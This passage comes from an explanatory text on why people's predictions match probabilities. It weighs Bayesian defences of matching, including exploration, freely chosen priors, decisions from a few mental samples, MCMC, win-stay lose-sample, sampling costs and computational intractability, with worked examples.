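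Feher da Silva and Baldo argue that looking for patterns is still worthwhile. With these odds, knowing the pattern raises accuracy by about 33 percentage points compared with always predicting 1, while matching on a random sequence lowers it by only about 11. If a creature had to be either a pattern learner or a maximiser for life, learning patterns would be the better choice as long as more than a quarter of the sequences it met had a learnable pattern.

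However, the simulation makes this an all-or-nothing choice. Each creature was an expert in one string, and none had ever met a random sequence, so they could not have evolved to tell the difference. Feher da Silva and Baldo doubt that a network that had evolved entirely among learnable patterns could recognise randomness, and they add that it is hard to know when to stop looking for a pattern. Those points are fair, but people can search without matching, as Koehler and James pointed out, and these creatures had no reason to learn to do so. The simulation shows that matching could be a by-product of a useful ability, but it does not show that matching is the best choice.

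### Guessing in order to learn

Sometimes it is worth choosing an option that looks worse in order to learn more about it. Suppose a doctor can give each patient one of two new drugs and sees only how that patient responds. The first drug has worked for 7 of 10 patients and the second for 1 of 2. The first looks better, but the doctor knows very little about the second and won't learn more unless someone takes it.

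In 1933 William Thompson proposed choosing each option with a probability equal to the posterior probability that it is the best one, a solution now called Thompson sampling. The doctor can do this by drawing a plausible success rate for each drug from their current beliefs and giving the drug with the higher draw. If the doctor began by considering all success rates equally likely, there is about a 27% chance that the second drug is better, so the next patient has that chance of getting it. If the drug keeps failing, this probability falls towards zero and the doctor stops using it. Thompson sampling isn't exactly optimal for a fixed number of patients, but it performs very well in the long run.

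Thompson sampling is a form of posterior matching with a sound justification, but there are two problems with using it to explain how people predict the lights. The first is that it matches the probability that an option is best, not how often that option is correct. After the left light has come on in 7 of 10 trials, someone who began with no idea of the odds should be about 89% sure that left is the more likely light. After 70 of 100, they should be more than 99.99% sure. A person who used Thompson sampling would therefore predict left on nearly every trial long before the end of a typical experiment.

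The other problem is that there is nothing to explore in the light task. The value of a prediction is the chance that it is correct now, plus the value of what the person can win later with the information they will have then. In the drug problem, the second part depends on which drug the doctor gives. In the light task, the person sees the result whatever they predict, so the second part is the same for both predictions, and they differ only in their chance of being correct now.

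Feher da Silva and colleagues accept this argument but think uncertainty can lead people to explore even where exploring can't help, particularly if they believe that a perfect strategy exists and they just haven't found it yet. They cite earlier work in which people did better after being told repeatedly that they wouldn't be able to predict every outcome. Such exploration may well be a cause of matching, but a habit that is useful elsewhere doesn't make matching the best choice here.

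Experiments such as the one about the deer leave even less room for exploration. The child gives one answer, doesn't find out whether it was right, and never gets to use the information again.

Eberhardt and Danks also consider Joshua Tenenbaum's suggestion, which draws on PAC-Bayesian ("probably approximately correct") theory, a branch of machine learning. The theory puts limits on how badly a learner will do on new cases, even if none of the learner's hypotheses is true. Choosing a hypothesis at random according to the posterior gives the tightest limits for some tasks, but those tasks already require something like matching, such as picking hypotheses at random or taking a weighted average. When the task is to pick the single hypothesis most likely to be true, the best choice under both PAC-Bayesian theory and expected utility is the one with the highest posterior.

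### A prior for every set of guesses

Defences that appeal to people's beliefs about the world are risky, because a theorist can find some belief to justify almost anything. In 2011 Matt Jones and Bradley Love criticised what they called Bayesian Fundamentalism, partly for being unconstrained by evidence. In *Is everyone Bayes?*, a commentary published alongside that article, Speekenbrink and Shanks (2011) observed that critics often make this charge without justifying it. They sketched a proof that any behaviour is consistent with Bayesian rationality if the theorist is free to choose the priors, likelihoods and utilities.

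Their example has three trials. (The printed version lost its "less than" signs, and the erratum to *Is everyone Bayes?* restores them.) In terms of the two lights, suppose the right light comes on three times in a row and a person predicts left every time, which is the worst possible performance. We can list the eight possible sequences in the order right-right-right, right-right-left, right-left-right, right-left-left and so on to left-left-left, and give them prior weights of 1 through 8. Dividing each weight by the total of 36 turns it into a probability.

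| Lights so far | Probability that left is next | Best prediction | Light that comes on |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26/36 = 0.72 | Left | Right |
| Right | 7/10 = 0.70 | Left | Right |
| Right, right | 2/3 = 0.67 | Left | Right |

Each time the right light comes on, Bayes' rule eliminates half the remaining sequences, and those left still favour the left light. Every prediction is the best available, given what the person believes.

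The method works for any number of trials and any set of predictions. At each step, the theorist gives more than half of the remaining probability to whatever the person is about to predict and leaves the rest for what actually happens. Since only one sequence occurs, these assignments can't contradict each other. One prior makes 300 matched predictions optimal, and another makes the opposite prediction optimal on every one of those trials. If the theorist picks the prior after seeing what the person predicted, calling the person Bayesian doesn't explain the predictions.

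A theory becomes testable again when it limits which priors people can have. One natural limit is exchangeability, which means that sequences with the same number of left lights must have the same prior probability, whatever their order. The prior in the example breaks this rule because it gives right-right-left a weight of 2, right-left-right 3 and left-right-right 5.

Suppose a person has an exchangeable prior, meaning they think the order of left and right lights doesn't affect the probability of a series, however long it is. The mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved that their beliefs are then equivalent to thinking the left light has a fixed but unknown chance of coming on. Seeing the left light can therefore never make them think left is less likely next time. If they predict left, see the left light and then predict right, at least one of the two predictions wasn't optimal, unless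 they thought the two lights were equally likely. When the left light comes on 70% of the time, a person who predicts it at random 70% of the time makes this switch on about 15% of trials, or 44 times in 300. Without such ties, no exchangeable prior can make those predictions optimal if correct guesses of left and right are worth the same.

Exchangeability doesn't rule out every strange set of predictions. Someone already convinced that left was more likely could reasonably predict it three times and be wrong each time. The condition about length also matters. When someone draws marbles from a small bag without putting them back, the order still doesn't matter, but each green marble makes another green one less likely. A person who thought of the lights this way would have a reason to switch after a correct guess. But a bag that lasted 300 trials would have to be very large, so each draw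 would barely change the odds.

Defences based on runs and patterns have to give up exchangeability, because they assume that the order of past events helps a person predict the next one. They can still be tested if the theorist says beforehand what kind of order people expect. Someone who expects runs should predict whichever light came on last, and should stop doing so if runs fail to appear. Changing a person's expectations with a cue, as Green and colleagues did, should change their choices in a direction the theorist can state before seeing the data.

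## How deciding from a few mental samples produces matching

Vul and colleagues developed another defence, the sampling defence, to reconcile matching with Bayesian models. It keeps the goal and the environment as the experimenter describes them and revises the third part of a rational analysis, the limits on computation. Perhaps people face the problem that a Bayesian model describes but can't work out the exact answer. Instead, they may imagine a few possibilities, each with a chance equal to its posterior probability, and choose whatever would work best if those were the only ones. Someone who imagines just one possibility will match.

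The defence fills in Marr's algorithmic level, which Bayesian models usually leave open. Computer scientists and statisticians often approximate Bayesian inference because their problems are too large to solve exactly. Many of their methods are guaranteed to reach any desired accuracy, given enough computing. *Rational approximations to rational models* (Sanborn, Griffiths and Navarro, 2010) proposes treating these methods as hypotheses about how the mind works, and calls these hypotheses "rational process models". *Bridging Levels of Analysis for Probabilistic Models of Cognition* names the Monte Carlo principle as a possible link between Marr's computational and algorithmic levels. The principle is to calculate with random samples from a probability distribution instead of with the distribution itself.

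The sampling defence weakens the first two of Eberhardt and Danks's four claims. Under this defence, people are only approximately Bayesian, and they choose the option with the highest expected utility in the possibilities they have sampled, which may not be the best option given everything they believe. With these weaker claims, the defence can explain why answers match the posterior in experiments that control priors and utilities.

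### Too many hypotheses to check

Bayes' rule divides by P(E), the overall probability of the evidence, which a person calculates by adding up a term for every hypothesis. This was easy for John's medical test, which had two hypotheses, and manageable for the deer story, which had 256. But the number of hypotheses grows very quickly when each one combines many smaller assumptions.

Suppose someone wants to know which of three events cause which others. In each pair, the first event may cause the second, the second may cause the first, or neither may cause the other. The three pairs therefore allow 3³ = 27 combinations. Two of these are loops in which each event causes the next, and ruling them out leaves 25. The number of possibilities grows rapidly as events are added. The same is true when sorting objects into groups, which is how some theories describe category learning.

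| Events or objects | Possible causal structures | Possible groupings |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 25 | 5 |
| 4 | 543 | 15 |
| 5 | 29,281 | 52 |
| 6 | 3,781,503 | 203 |
| 10 | about 4 × 10¹⁸ | 115,975 |

Sanborn and colleagues add that evidence usually arrives one piece at a time, so an exact reasoner has to revise the whole list after each observation.

None of this applies to the two lights, or to a die with seven green faces and three red ones. Vul and colleagues accept that exact calculation is straightforward in most small laboratory tasks. The defence therefore also has to assume that people use a method suited to hard problems even on easy ones. That assumption is plausible for a general-purpose way of thinking, but the difficulty of Bayesian inference doesn't establish it.

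### Choosing from a handful of samples

An ideal chooser works out each action's expected utility from the posterior probability of every possible state of the world. Someone who decides by sampling follows these steps instead:

1. Draw k possible states of the world, S₁ to Sₖ, each with a chance equal to its posterior probability.
2. For each action, add up what it would be worth in those k states.
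3. Take the action with the highest total, and break ties at random.

The totals no longer include the posterior probabilities, because a more probable state now gets more weight only by being sampled more often.

John's decision about treatment shows that this rule does more than copy frequencies. Treatment costs him 1 unit and untreated illness costs 10, so he should always take the treatment. If he draws one sample, he takes it only when he imagines being ill, which happens about a third of the time. If he draws three, a single "ill" is enough, because treatment would cost 3 across the three samples and going untreated would cost 10. He then takes the treatment about 70% of the time. With five samples, he takes it about 86% of the time.

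When all correct answers are worth the same, step 3 means giving the answer that comes up most often among the samples. With one sample, the person gives whichever answer they drew, so each answer appears with a frequency equal to its posterior probability. This is exact posterior matching, which Eberhardt and Danks's claim B describes. As the number of samples grows, the share favouring each answer approaches its posterior probability, so the person almost always gives the most probable answer and, with unlimited samples, maximises.

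For an odd number of samples and two possible answers, the chance that most samples favour the likelier answer is

q = Σ C(k, x) pˣ (1 − p)ᵏ⁻ˣ

where p is the posterior probability of that answer, x runs from (k + 1)/2 to k, and C(k, x) is the number of ways to pick x samples out of k. With three samples and p = 0.7, all three favour the left light with probability 0.343 and exactly two do with probability 0.441, so q is 0.784. At these odds the person is right with probability 0.3 + 0.4q, or about 0.614.

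| Samples per prediction | How often the person predicts the likelier light | How often the person is right |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (a pure guess) | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 70% | 58% |
| 3 | 78.4% | 61.4% |
| 5 | 83.7% | 63.5% |
| 11 | 92.2% | 66.9% |
| 21 | 97.4% | 68.9% |
| Unlimited | 100% | 70% |

The first sample adds eight percentage points to a person's accuracy, the next two add about three and a half, and the two after that add about two. A second sample without a third adds nothing, because the person makes the same choice as with the first sample if the two agree and picks at random if they disagree. With two samples, the person picks the more likely light with probability 0.49 + 0.42/2 = 0.7, the same as with one.

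Odds of 70/30 are close to the worst case for someone who draws few samples. When the two answers are almost equally probable, choosing the less probable one barely lowers accuracy. When one is almost certain, the first sample will nearly always be that answer. Vul and colleagues note that extra samples help most when p is around 0.7. Even there, a person needs 21 samples to recover about nine-tenths of the 12 points that matching loses. Statisticians who use these methods usually draw hundreds or thousands of samples, so the case for stopping after one or a few depends on how much time or effort it takes to draw more.

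The table also covers most of the behaviour that researchers see in the light task. Saldana and colleagues would classify someone who drew five or 11 samples per prediction as overmatching. Someone who drew three would usually count as a matcher, because 78% falls within their range for matching. It is even harder to tell how many samples people draw when there are more than two possible answers. If three hypotheses have posterior probabilities of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4, one sample per person leads 40% of people to choose the third, and three samples lead only 42% to choose it. A group's answers can therefore closely match a posterior whether each person draws one sample or three.

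People could also decide when to stop as they go. If the first three of five planned samples agree, the last two can't change the answer. One efficient rule is to keep drawing until one answer leads the other by a fixed number of samples, T. The odds of choosing the likelier answer are then

(p / (1 − p))ᵀ

When p = 0.7, a person who samples until one light leads by two predicts the likelier light 84.5% of the time after an average of about 3.4 samples, slightly more often than if they always drew five.

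This formula is Luce's choice rule for two options, with the exponent γ equal to T. Under this stopping rule, the exponent is the lead one option needs before a person answers. A lead of one means stopping after the first sample, which gives γ = 1 and exact matching.

### What a person has to imagine

Deciding from a few mental samples can explain matching in the light task only if the samples are outcomes. A person could instead sample a hypothesis about how often the left light comes on, as in Thompson sampling. After 100 trials, almost any frequency they sampled would favour the likelier light, so one sample would be enough to maximise. To match, the person has to imagine the next trial and predict whichever light comes on in it.

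The k-sample rule applies to any sample from a person's beliefs, but the theory predicts matching only if we also assume that people imagine single outcomes. That assumption seems natural when someone is asked what will happen next. It is a little odd for the die with seven green faces, because a person who can picture the die can see which colour is more common without imagining a roll.

In the deer story, the hypotheses correspond more closely to the answers. Each child samples one combination of causes. If cattails cause itching in that combination and the garden doesn't, the child answers "cattails"; if both cause itching, the child can pick either. Across many children, this produces the 80% of "cattails" answers that the model predicts.

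### How to sample from beliefs nobody has calculated

A process can draw hypotheses in proportion to their posterior probabilities without first calculating those probabilities. A loaded die, for example, lands on each face in proportion to its probability, even though nobody has calculated the probabilities. The theory requires a mental process that samples hypotheses in the same way.

The calculations above assume that each sample is an independent draw from the exact posterior. Zhu, Sanborn and Chater (2017), in *Mental Sampling in Multimodal Representations*, call this direct sampling and doubt that the mind can always do it. Direct sampling often requires the same sum over all hypotheses that made exact inference infeasible. Vul and colleagues acknowledge that producing one exact sample may take a lot of calculation, so a decision based on one sample may still require much thought.

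Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) methods avoid the sum by moving from one hypothesis to another. In a common version, a person starts with any hypothesis and considers an alternative. They switch if the alternative is more probable. Otherwise, they switch with a probability equal to the alternative's probability divided by the current hypothesis's. Both probabilities have P(E) as their denominator, so it cancels out, and the person needs to know only how probable the two hypotheses are relative to each other.

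John could sample his own diagnosis this way. Multiplying prior by likelihood gives 0.02375 for "ill" and 0.04875 for "healthy", a ratio of 0.49. At each step, he switches to "healthy" if he is imagining that he's ill, and switches to "ill" with probability 0.49 if he is imagining that he's healthy. Over many steps, he imagines being ill 0.49/1.49, or 33%, of the time, which equals his posterior probability of being ill, and he never has to work out how likely a positive test is overall.

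Gibbs sampling, another kind of MCMC, changes one part of a hypothesis at a time. Someone thinking about the deer would ask whether the pine grove causes itching, given what they currently think about the other places, then ask the same about the garden, and so on. Going through all the places once takes eight comparisons instead of evaluating all 256 combinations.

The early steps of these methods depend heavily on where the person starts. Suppose someone begins by assuming that nothing causes itching, then considers the pine grove first and the cattails last. Nothing else yet explains Monday's spots, so the person almost certainly decides that the pine grove causes itching. The same happens with the other six changing places. Every morning then has an explanation before the person gets to the cattails, so the chance of accepting them as a cause is only about 41%. That chance rises to about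 65% after a second pass and 93% after a fifth, while the correct posterior is above 99%.

A sampler's early steps depend on where it started, so statisticians discard them as "burn-in". They may then keep only every tenth step, say, because neighbouring steps tend to be similar. A person who stopped after one pass would have drawn a sample, but not from the posterior. If everyone did this from the same starting point, the group's answers wouldn't match the posterior either. One sample per person produces exact matching only if the sampler has run long enough that its starting point no longer affects the result.

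Similar samples also improve a decision less than independent ones. Suppose that after the first sample, each new one has a 50% chance of repeating the one before and is otherwise a fresh draw. With p = 0.7, the majority of three such samples matches the more likely light 72% of the time, versus 78% for three independent samples. A person might therefore consider several possibilities and still choose almost as if they had considered only one.

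More recent versions of the theory make this similarity central. In *The Autocorrelated Bayesian Sampler*, Zhu, Sundh and colleagues (2023) assume that the brain can't read posterior probabilities directly and has only a series of related samples. In their model, choices follow the majority of the samples, and the same series affects people's estimates, confidence and response times. On this view, variability in people's judgments comes mostly from sampling and less from imprecise senses. In *Noise in Cognition*, Sanborn, Zhu and colleagues (2025) go further, arguing that the randomness is useful because it leads people to consider alternative hypotheses.

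A sampler that moves in small steps can also get stuck. If two very different hypotheses are both plausible and everything between them is implausible, a short run will probably find only one. Mental Sampling proposes running several linked searches at once, some of which treat improbable hypotheses as less improbable than they are and so cross the gaps more easily. This solves the problem but requires more computation, which the mind was assumed to have in short supply.

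### Keeping one hypothesis at a time

When evidence arrives gradually, a person can update a few samples instead of starting again. In a particle filter, these samples are hypotheses called particles. Each new observation gives more weight to the particles under which it was likely. The person can then draw a new set in proportion to the weights, which copies the hypotheses that predicted the observations well and drops the others.

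With one particle, a person sorting objects into categories puts each new object into an existing group or a new one at random, with probabilities that depend on how well it fits, and never revises that choice. There are at most ten options for the tenth object, although ten objects can be grouped in 115,975 ways. John Anderson's original model of categorisation worked similarly but always chose the most probable group, so everyone who saw the same objects in the same order would sort them identically. Sanborn and colleagues found that a filter with one particle described people's category learning well.

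With a single particle, however, accuracy is no longer guaranteed. If later evidence makes an early choice improbable, the person still keeps it because they have no other particle to replace it. As with a short run of Gibbs sampling, the choices of a group of such people won't necessarily match the posterior.

Bonawitz, Denison and colleagues (2014), in *Win-Stay, Lose-Sample*, describe a rule that also keeps only one hypothesis at a time but does make the group match exactly. It has four steps:

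1. Draw a first hypothesis from the prior.
2. After each new piece of evidence, keep the current hypothesis with a probability equal to the likelihood, meaning how probable it made that evidence.
3. Otherwise, draw a new hypothesis from the posterior, taking all the evidence so far into account. This may turn out to be the same hypothesis again.
4. When someone asks for an answer, give the current hypothesis.

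The name refers to win-stay, lose-shift, the shortcut some people use with the lights. Here, a "win" is evidence that was likely under the hypothesis, and after a "loss" the learner draws again instead of automatically switching.

One of their tasks involves a machine that lights up when someone puts certain blocks on it. Red blocks work five times in six, green blocks three times in six, and blue blocks once in six. A block has lost its colour, and the learner has to guess what it was. Suppose 180 learners begin with all three colours equally likely, and then the block lights the machine once. On average, their guesses change as follows:

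| Colour | First guess | Keep that guess | Reach it by a new draw | Total afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 60 | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Green | 60 | 30 | 30 | 60 |
| Blue | 60 | 10 | 10 | 20 |

The totals are in the ratio 5 to 3 to 1, which is exactly the posterior.

This is no accident of the numbers. The chance of holding hypothesis H and keeping it is P(H) × P(E | H), which by Bayes' rule equals P(E) × P(H | E). The overall chance of drawing again is 1 − P(E), and a new draw produces H with probability P(H | E). Adding the two routes gives

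P(E) × P(H | E) + (1 − P(E)) × P(H | E) = P(H | E)

After the next observation the same argument applies, with the current posterior as the new prior.

Although the group matches at every stage, its members are slow to change their minds. A learner who first guessed red has about a 93% chance of guessing red again after the machine lights up, compared with 56% for someone who drew a fresh sample each time. Both methods give the same totals, but researchers can distinguish them by asking each person for several guesses.

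Half of the learners in this example had to draw again. Bonawitz and colleagues describe a more efficient version in which learners compare how well the hypotheses explain the new evidence and always keep their current guess if it explains the evidence best. With the same numbers, everyone who guessed red would stay, along with three-fifths of those who guessed green and one-fifth of those who guessed blue. Only 40% would draw again, and the totals would be the same. But learners would have to consider the other hypotheses after every observation, which the simpler rule avoids.

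Neither version explains where a new draw comes from. Bonawitz and colleagues acknowledge that step 3 still requires a sample from the posterior, and suggest that people could use MCMC to get one. Win-stay, lose-sample would then reduce how often people have to draw a sample, but wouldn't make drawing one any easier. If people cut the MCMC run short, their draws would again depend on where the run started, and the proof that the group matches the posterior would no longer hold.

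## What a sample costs and when one is enough

Someone predicting the 70/30 lights needs about 21 mental samples per prediction to recover most of the accuracy lost by matching, so anyone who defends matching as sampling has to explain why people would stop after one. Vul and colleagues point out that samples take time, and that a person who spends less time on each decision can make more decisions. That person can then earn more in total despite being right less often.

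In their simplest example, a person has 100 seconds to choose repeatedly between two options. Each choice takes one second, and each correct choice earns a dollar. Someone who guesses makes 100 choices and wins about $50. If a mental sample also takes a second, someone who draws one before each choice makes only 50 choices and would have to get all of them right to win as much.

### Reward per unit of time

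The calculation depends on R, the time an action takes divided by the time a sample takes. If we measure time in samples, a decision based on k samples takes R + k, so the reward rate is

(expected payoff with k samples) / (R + k)

Suppose a correct choice wins 1 and a wrong one loses 1. The expected payoff is then twice the accuracy, minus 1. With one sample the accuracy is p² + (1 − p)², so the payoff is (2p − 1)². Vul and colleagues assume that the person doesn't know p and considers every value equally likely. The average payoff over all those values is 1/3. With three samples the payoff is (3x² − x⁴)/2, where x is 2p − 1, and the average is 2/5. One sample and three samples earn at the same rate when

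(1/3) / (R + 1) = (2/5) / (R + 3)

which gives R = 9. Below that, the two extra samples take more time than they are worth. Vul and colleagues, who present this result as a graph, put the limit at about 10.

Their formula also covers the case where p is known to be 0.7, which they don't work out separately. The results for both cases are:

| Samples | Average payoff, p unknown | Best when R is | Payoff, p = 0.7 | Best when R is |
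|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.33 | below 9 | 0.16 | below 3.8 |
| 3 | 0.40 | 9 to 25 | 0.23 | 3.8 to 7.7 |
| 5 | 0.43 | 25 to 49 | 0.27 | 7.7 to 13.2 |
| 7 | 0.44 | 49 to 81 | 0.30 | 13.2 to 20.5 |

When p is unknown, the limits are the squares of odd numbers, so the best number of samples grows roughly with the square root of R. Even if acting takes 100 times as long as sampling, nine samples are enough.

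When p is 0.7, extra samples are worth more, as Vul and colleagues acknowledge. They think a ratio near 10 is reasonable for most experiments. At that ratio, the best number of samples is five, and a person who drew five would overmatch, predicting the likelier light 84% of the time.

Matching does better under the payments used in most light experiments, which reward correct predictions and don't penalise wrong ones. A pure guess then wins half the time. At 70/30 odds, one sample gives the highest reward rate when R is between about 6 and 34. Below that range, guessing without sampling is best. If p is unknown, one sample is best when R is between 3 and 39.

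The best number of samples is often only slightly better than nearby numbers. When p is unknown, wrong answers are penalised and the ratio is 10, taking three samples earns about 1.5% more per unit of time than taking one, while taking five earns about 6% less than taking one. A person adjusting the number by trial and error would have trouble noticing such small differences.

Vul and colleagues find similar results for other kinds of decision. With as many as 32 options, one sample is still best over a wide range of ratios, though the best number rises faster as samples become easier to draw. At a fixed ratio, the best number rises with the logarithm of the number of options, as do people's response times (the Hick–Hyman law). When the answer is a position or a quantity and the reward depends on being close, many samples help only if the task is moderately hard. Vul and colleagues compare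 this to throwing a ball of paper into a bin, where careful aim helps from across the room but makes no difference if the bin is right under your hand or at the bottom of the Empire State Building.

### Why sample when you already know the answer?

These comparisons assume that a person has to draw new samples for every decision. In the light task, a person can work out once which light is more likely and remember it. Predicting that light then takes no samples and is right 70% of the time. If a right answer is worth 1 and a wrong answer is worth minus 1, the remembered answer earns an average of 0.4 per trial. Drawing one new sample per trial earns 0.16 and takes longer, so the remembered answer is better for every value of R.

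Vul and colleagues recognise that storing samples makes sense when many decisions depend on the same information, and they expect people to draw more samples in such cases. We can use their formula to estimate how many. If one set of samples serves N decisions, each decision bears only 1/N of the sampling time, which has the same effect as multiplying R by N. For 300 trials with R = 9, p unknown and wrong answers penalised, the best plan is to draw 51 samples once. With 70/30 odds, the majority of those samples would favour the likelier light more than 99% of the time, and the person would then predict it on every trial.

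Reusing a single sample wouldn't make individuals match either. About 70% of people would predict the more likely light every time, and the other 30% would predict the less likely one every time. The group would predict the more likely light 70% of the time on average. But in the longer experiment by Saldana and colleagues, none of the 39 people who chose between two shapes settled on the worse one.

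The argument from the effort of sampling therefore counts against matching in the task where psychologists first found it. A defender could say that people don't trust the odds to stay fixed, but that explanation depends more on their beliefs about the world than on the effort of thinking. The mind may also use one general method without checking whether an easier one would do. That may be true for the first few trials, but it is harder to believe after several hundred, because habits let people avoid thinking with little effort. Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, treat habits as a sensible way to save computation, and they cite research in which people remember a hypothesis they have generated and retrieve it when a related question comes up.

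Stored answers are less of a problem for the defence in experiments on inference, because a child who hears about the deer for the first time has no earlier answer to remember.

### Do people think harder when more is at stake?

Vul and colleagues expect people to draw more samples when the stakes are higher, but their reward-rate formula doesn't predict this. If every payoff doubles, the reward rate doubles for every number of samples, so the best number stays the same. Doubling the payoffs doubles what a person gains from a better choice, but it also doubles what they could have earned by spending the thinking time on more trials.

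The prediction does follow if time has some value outside the task. This is realistic for most matching experiments, because they gave everyone a fixed number of trials, so people who answered quickly finished early instead of earning more.

Suppose each sample takes time worth s cents, a correct answer wins m cents and a wrong one loses m cents. With p unknown, drawing three samples instead of one earns m/15 cents more on average and costs 2s cents more, so it is worthwhile when m is more than 30 times s. If a person values time at $10 an hour and takes a fifth of a second per sample, each sample costs about 0.06 cents. That person should draw one sample when m is one cent, three when it is two cents and seven when it is ten cents.

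To test whether people respond to stakes, Vul and colleagues analysed 25 of the studies in Vulkan's review. They measured the stakes of each study as the average amount a person would gain per trial by maximising instead of matching, which is

(1 − p)(2p − 1) × (reward for a right answer − reward for a wrong one)

At 70/30 odds with one cent per correct prediction, the stakes are 0.12 cents per trial. With ten cents, they are 1.2 cents.

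They estimated the number of samples from people's choices. If people choose an option with probability p on a fraction q of trials, the exponent in Luce's choice rule is

log(q / (1 − q)) / log(p / (1 − p))

They interpret this exponent as how many more samples must favor one option than the other before a person stops sampling. If a group predicts the 70% light on 85% of trials, the exponent is about 2.05, which implies that people draw about 3.6 samples per prediction on average.

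Studies with higher stakes had higher estimates. The correlation between the logarithms of the two was 0.61 (95% confidence interval 0.28 to 0.81). Some of this could be an artefact of the formulas, since both quantities depend on p, but that is unlikely to be the main explanation. The part of the stakes formula that depends on p varies only between 0.08 and 0.125 as p goes from 0.6 to 0.9, so most of the variation in stakes must come from the payments.

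A bigger problem is that the formula converts any preference for the likelier option into samples, whatever caused it. The eight maximisers and twelve guessers from the earlier example together predict the left light 70% of the time, which gives an estimate of one sample per prediction. If higher pay persuades six of the guessers to maximise, the group predicts left 85% of the time and the estimate rises to 3.6. Nobody drew the estimated number of samples in either case.

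The studies also came from different laboratories and differed in more than their stakes. Shanks and colleagues found that payment, feedback and training all helped people maximise, so a study that paid more and trained people longer would get a higher estimate for two reasons. Changing the payments within one experiment is a better test. In the film-star experiment by Lo and colleagues, the group with more to gain from a correct guess maximised less, although the groups also differed in whether a wrong answer earned anything. The correlation across studies is good evidence that people maximise more in experiments with higher stakes, but it can't show that they do so by drawing more samples.

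### What counts as one sample

A sample in this calculation must be an exact, independent draw from the posterior, and Vul and colleagues expect producing one to be "a rather slow process". Yet they base their suggested ratio of 10, which they call speculation, on the assumptions that a trial lasts a few seconds and that considering a hypothesis takes a few hundred milliseconds.

These two descriptions of a sample are hard to combine. If an exact sample takes 50 steps of Markov chain Monte Carlo at a tenth of a second each, it takes five seconds, as long as a whole trial in Norman Anderson's light experiments. That makes R about 1, and without penalties for wrong answers, the best choice is then a random guess. A person could stop after a few steps, but then a group's answers may not match the posterior.

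Lieder and Griffiths describe research that applies the argument about sampling time to anchoring, where people's numerical estimates often stay too close to an initial guess. A person starts with a guess and makes a series of random adjustments that would eventually lead to the Bayesian answer. Since each adjustment takes time, it can be best to stop while the estimate is still biased. By the same reasoning, we would expect answers in the deer story to lean towards whichever cause a child considered first, even after the child has heard about the whole week. The more the time for each step matters, the less reason we have to expect people's answers to match the posterior exactly.

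Vul and colleagues add that samples may take effort and energy as well as time, and may be less useful than they assumed if the world changes while a person thinks or if the person's beliefs are inaccurate. All of these factors would make it better to draw fewer samples. They help explain why someone would stop after one sample instead of three, but they can also favour drawing none.

### Rare disasters

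One sample is a poor basis for a decision when the possible outcomes differ greatly in importance. If John bases his treatment decision on one sample, he loses about 2.5 units on average, compared with 1 if he always accepts.

Vul and colleagues give Russian roulette as a more extreme example. With one bullet in six chambers, a person who imagines a single outcome has about an 83% chance of not imagining the gun firing. Someone who imagines three outcomes still misses it 58% of the time. If a disaster has a 1% chance of happening, a person needs about 300 samples to have a 95% chance of thinking of it at least once.

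They suggest that people may imagine high-stakes possibilities more often than their probabilities warrant. This could help people take serious risks into account and could explain why they sometimes overestimate how often dramatic events happen. But if people sampled this way, the theory would no longer predict that they draw possibilities in proportion to the posterior when the stakes differ. When all correct answers are worth the same, as in the light task, the adjustment would have no effect and people could still match.

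### Approximate answers can be just as hard

Another objection concerns the reason for sampling, which is that exact Bayesian inference is often infeasible. In *Bayesian Intractability is not an Ailment that Approximation Can Cure* (2011), Kwisthout, Wareham and van Rooij agree that the mind probably uses quick, inexact methods, but argue that approximation doesn't in general make an infeasible computation feasible.

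Their example is the task of finding the most probable explanation. A person has some observations, a set of hypotheses that may each be true or false, and a network that represents how they all depend on each other. The aim is to find the combination of true and false hypotheses with the highest posterior probability. Computer scientists have proved that this problem is NP-hard. If a method could solve every case in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, it would also provide polynomial-time solutions to a huge family of other problems. Most computer scientists think no such method exists.

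Kwisthout and colleagues cite proofs that finding a good explanation, rather than the best one, is also NP-hard. This holds whether "good" means a combination whose probability is close to the highest or one whose probability is at least some fixed level, for any level between 0 and 1.

These proofs are about finding a probable explanation, while the sampling defence only requires people to draw one at random. But the two tasks are closely related. Suppose one combination has a posterior probability of at least one half. Ten exact samples would include it more than 99.9% of the time, and the person could identify it by comparing the probabilities of the ten. So a method that always produced exact samples quickly would almost always find the probable explanation quickly too. Kwisthout (2016), in *The Parameterized Complexity of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Networks*, says that inference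 in such networks is intractable in general, both by exact calculation and by sampling.

Vul and colleagues mention the objection but don't answer it, since their calculation assumes that people can draw samples from the posterior. Kwisthout and colleagues suggest a possible answer, which is that people face only some of the problems these proofs cover. Approximate methods can run quickly and perform well on particular kinds of problem, and Kwisthout and colleagues want psychologists to specify which kinds and show that the problems people face are among them.

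One such restriction is that the network of dependencies is nearly tree-like, which computer scientists call bounded tree width. But this restriction also makes it feasible to find the most probable explanation exactly, so people would have less need to sample. The sampling defence needs problems that are easy to sample from but hard to solve exactly. These probably exist, because *Complexity of Inference in Bayesian Networks* notes that, under standard assumptions, some distributions are quick to sample from but not quick to calculate. Defenders would still have to show that everyday problems are of this kind.

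People may still sample in small problems like the light task and the deer story, but these points weaken the argument that they do so because they need sampling for hard problems.

### Who sets the costs?

Vul and colleagues' argument is an example of resource rationality, the standard by which a mental process is rational if it makes the best use of limited time and computing power. In the 1950s the economist and psychologist Herbert Simon argued that a rational strategy has to suit both the environment and the limits of the mind. Computer scientists later developed a precise version for programs that run on limited hardware. Lieder and Griffiths apply that version to people. Out of all the strategies a brain can carry out, the best one for a given situation has the highest value of

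E[utility of the result] − E[cost of reaching it]

where E stands for the average over what might happen. The cost depends on how long the strategy takes, how much of the mind's capacity it uses, and what else the person could do with that time and capacity. (In discussing the calculation by Vul and colleagues, Lieder and Griffiths say that one sample is best when acting takes at most three times as long as sampling. With no penalty for errors and p unknown, three is actually the ratio at which the first sample becomes worth drawing.)

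To apply the theory, a researcher follows much the same steps as in rational analysis, but also proposes which operations the mind can perform and how much time or effort each one takes. If the predictions are wrong, the researcher can revise these estimates as well as the description of the problem. People don't have to work out the best strategy themselves, because evolution, development or learning may already have given them a good one.

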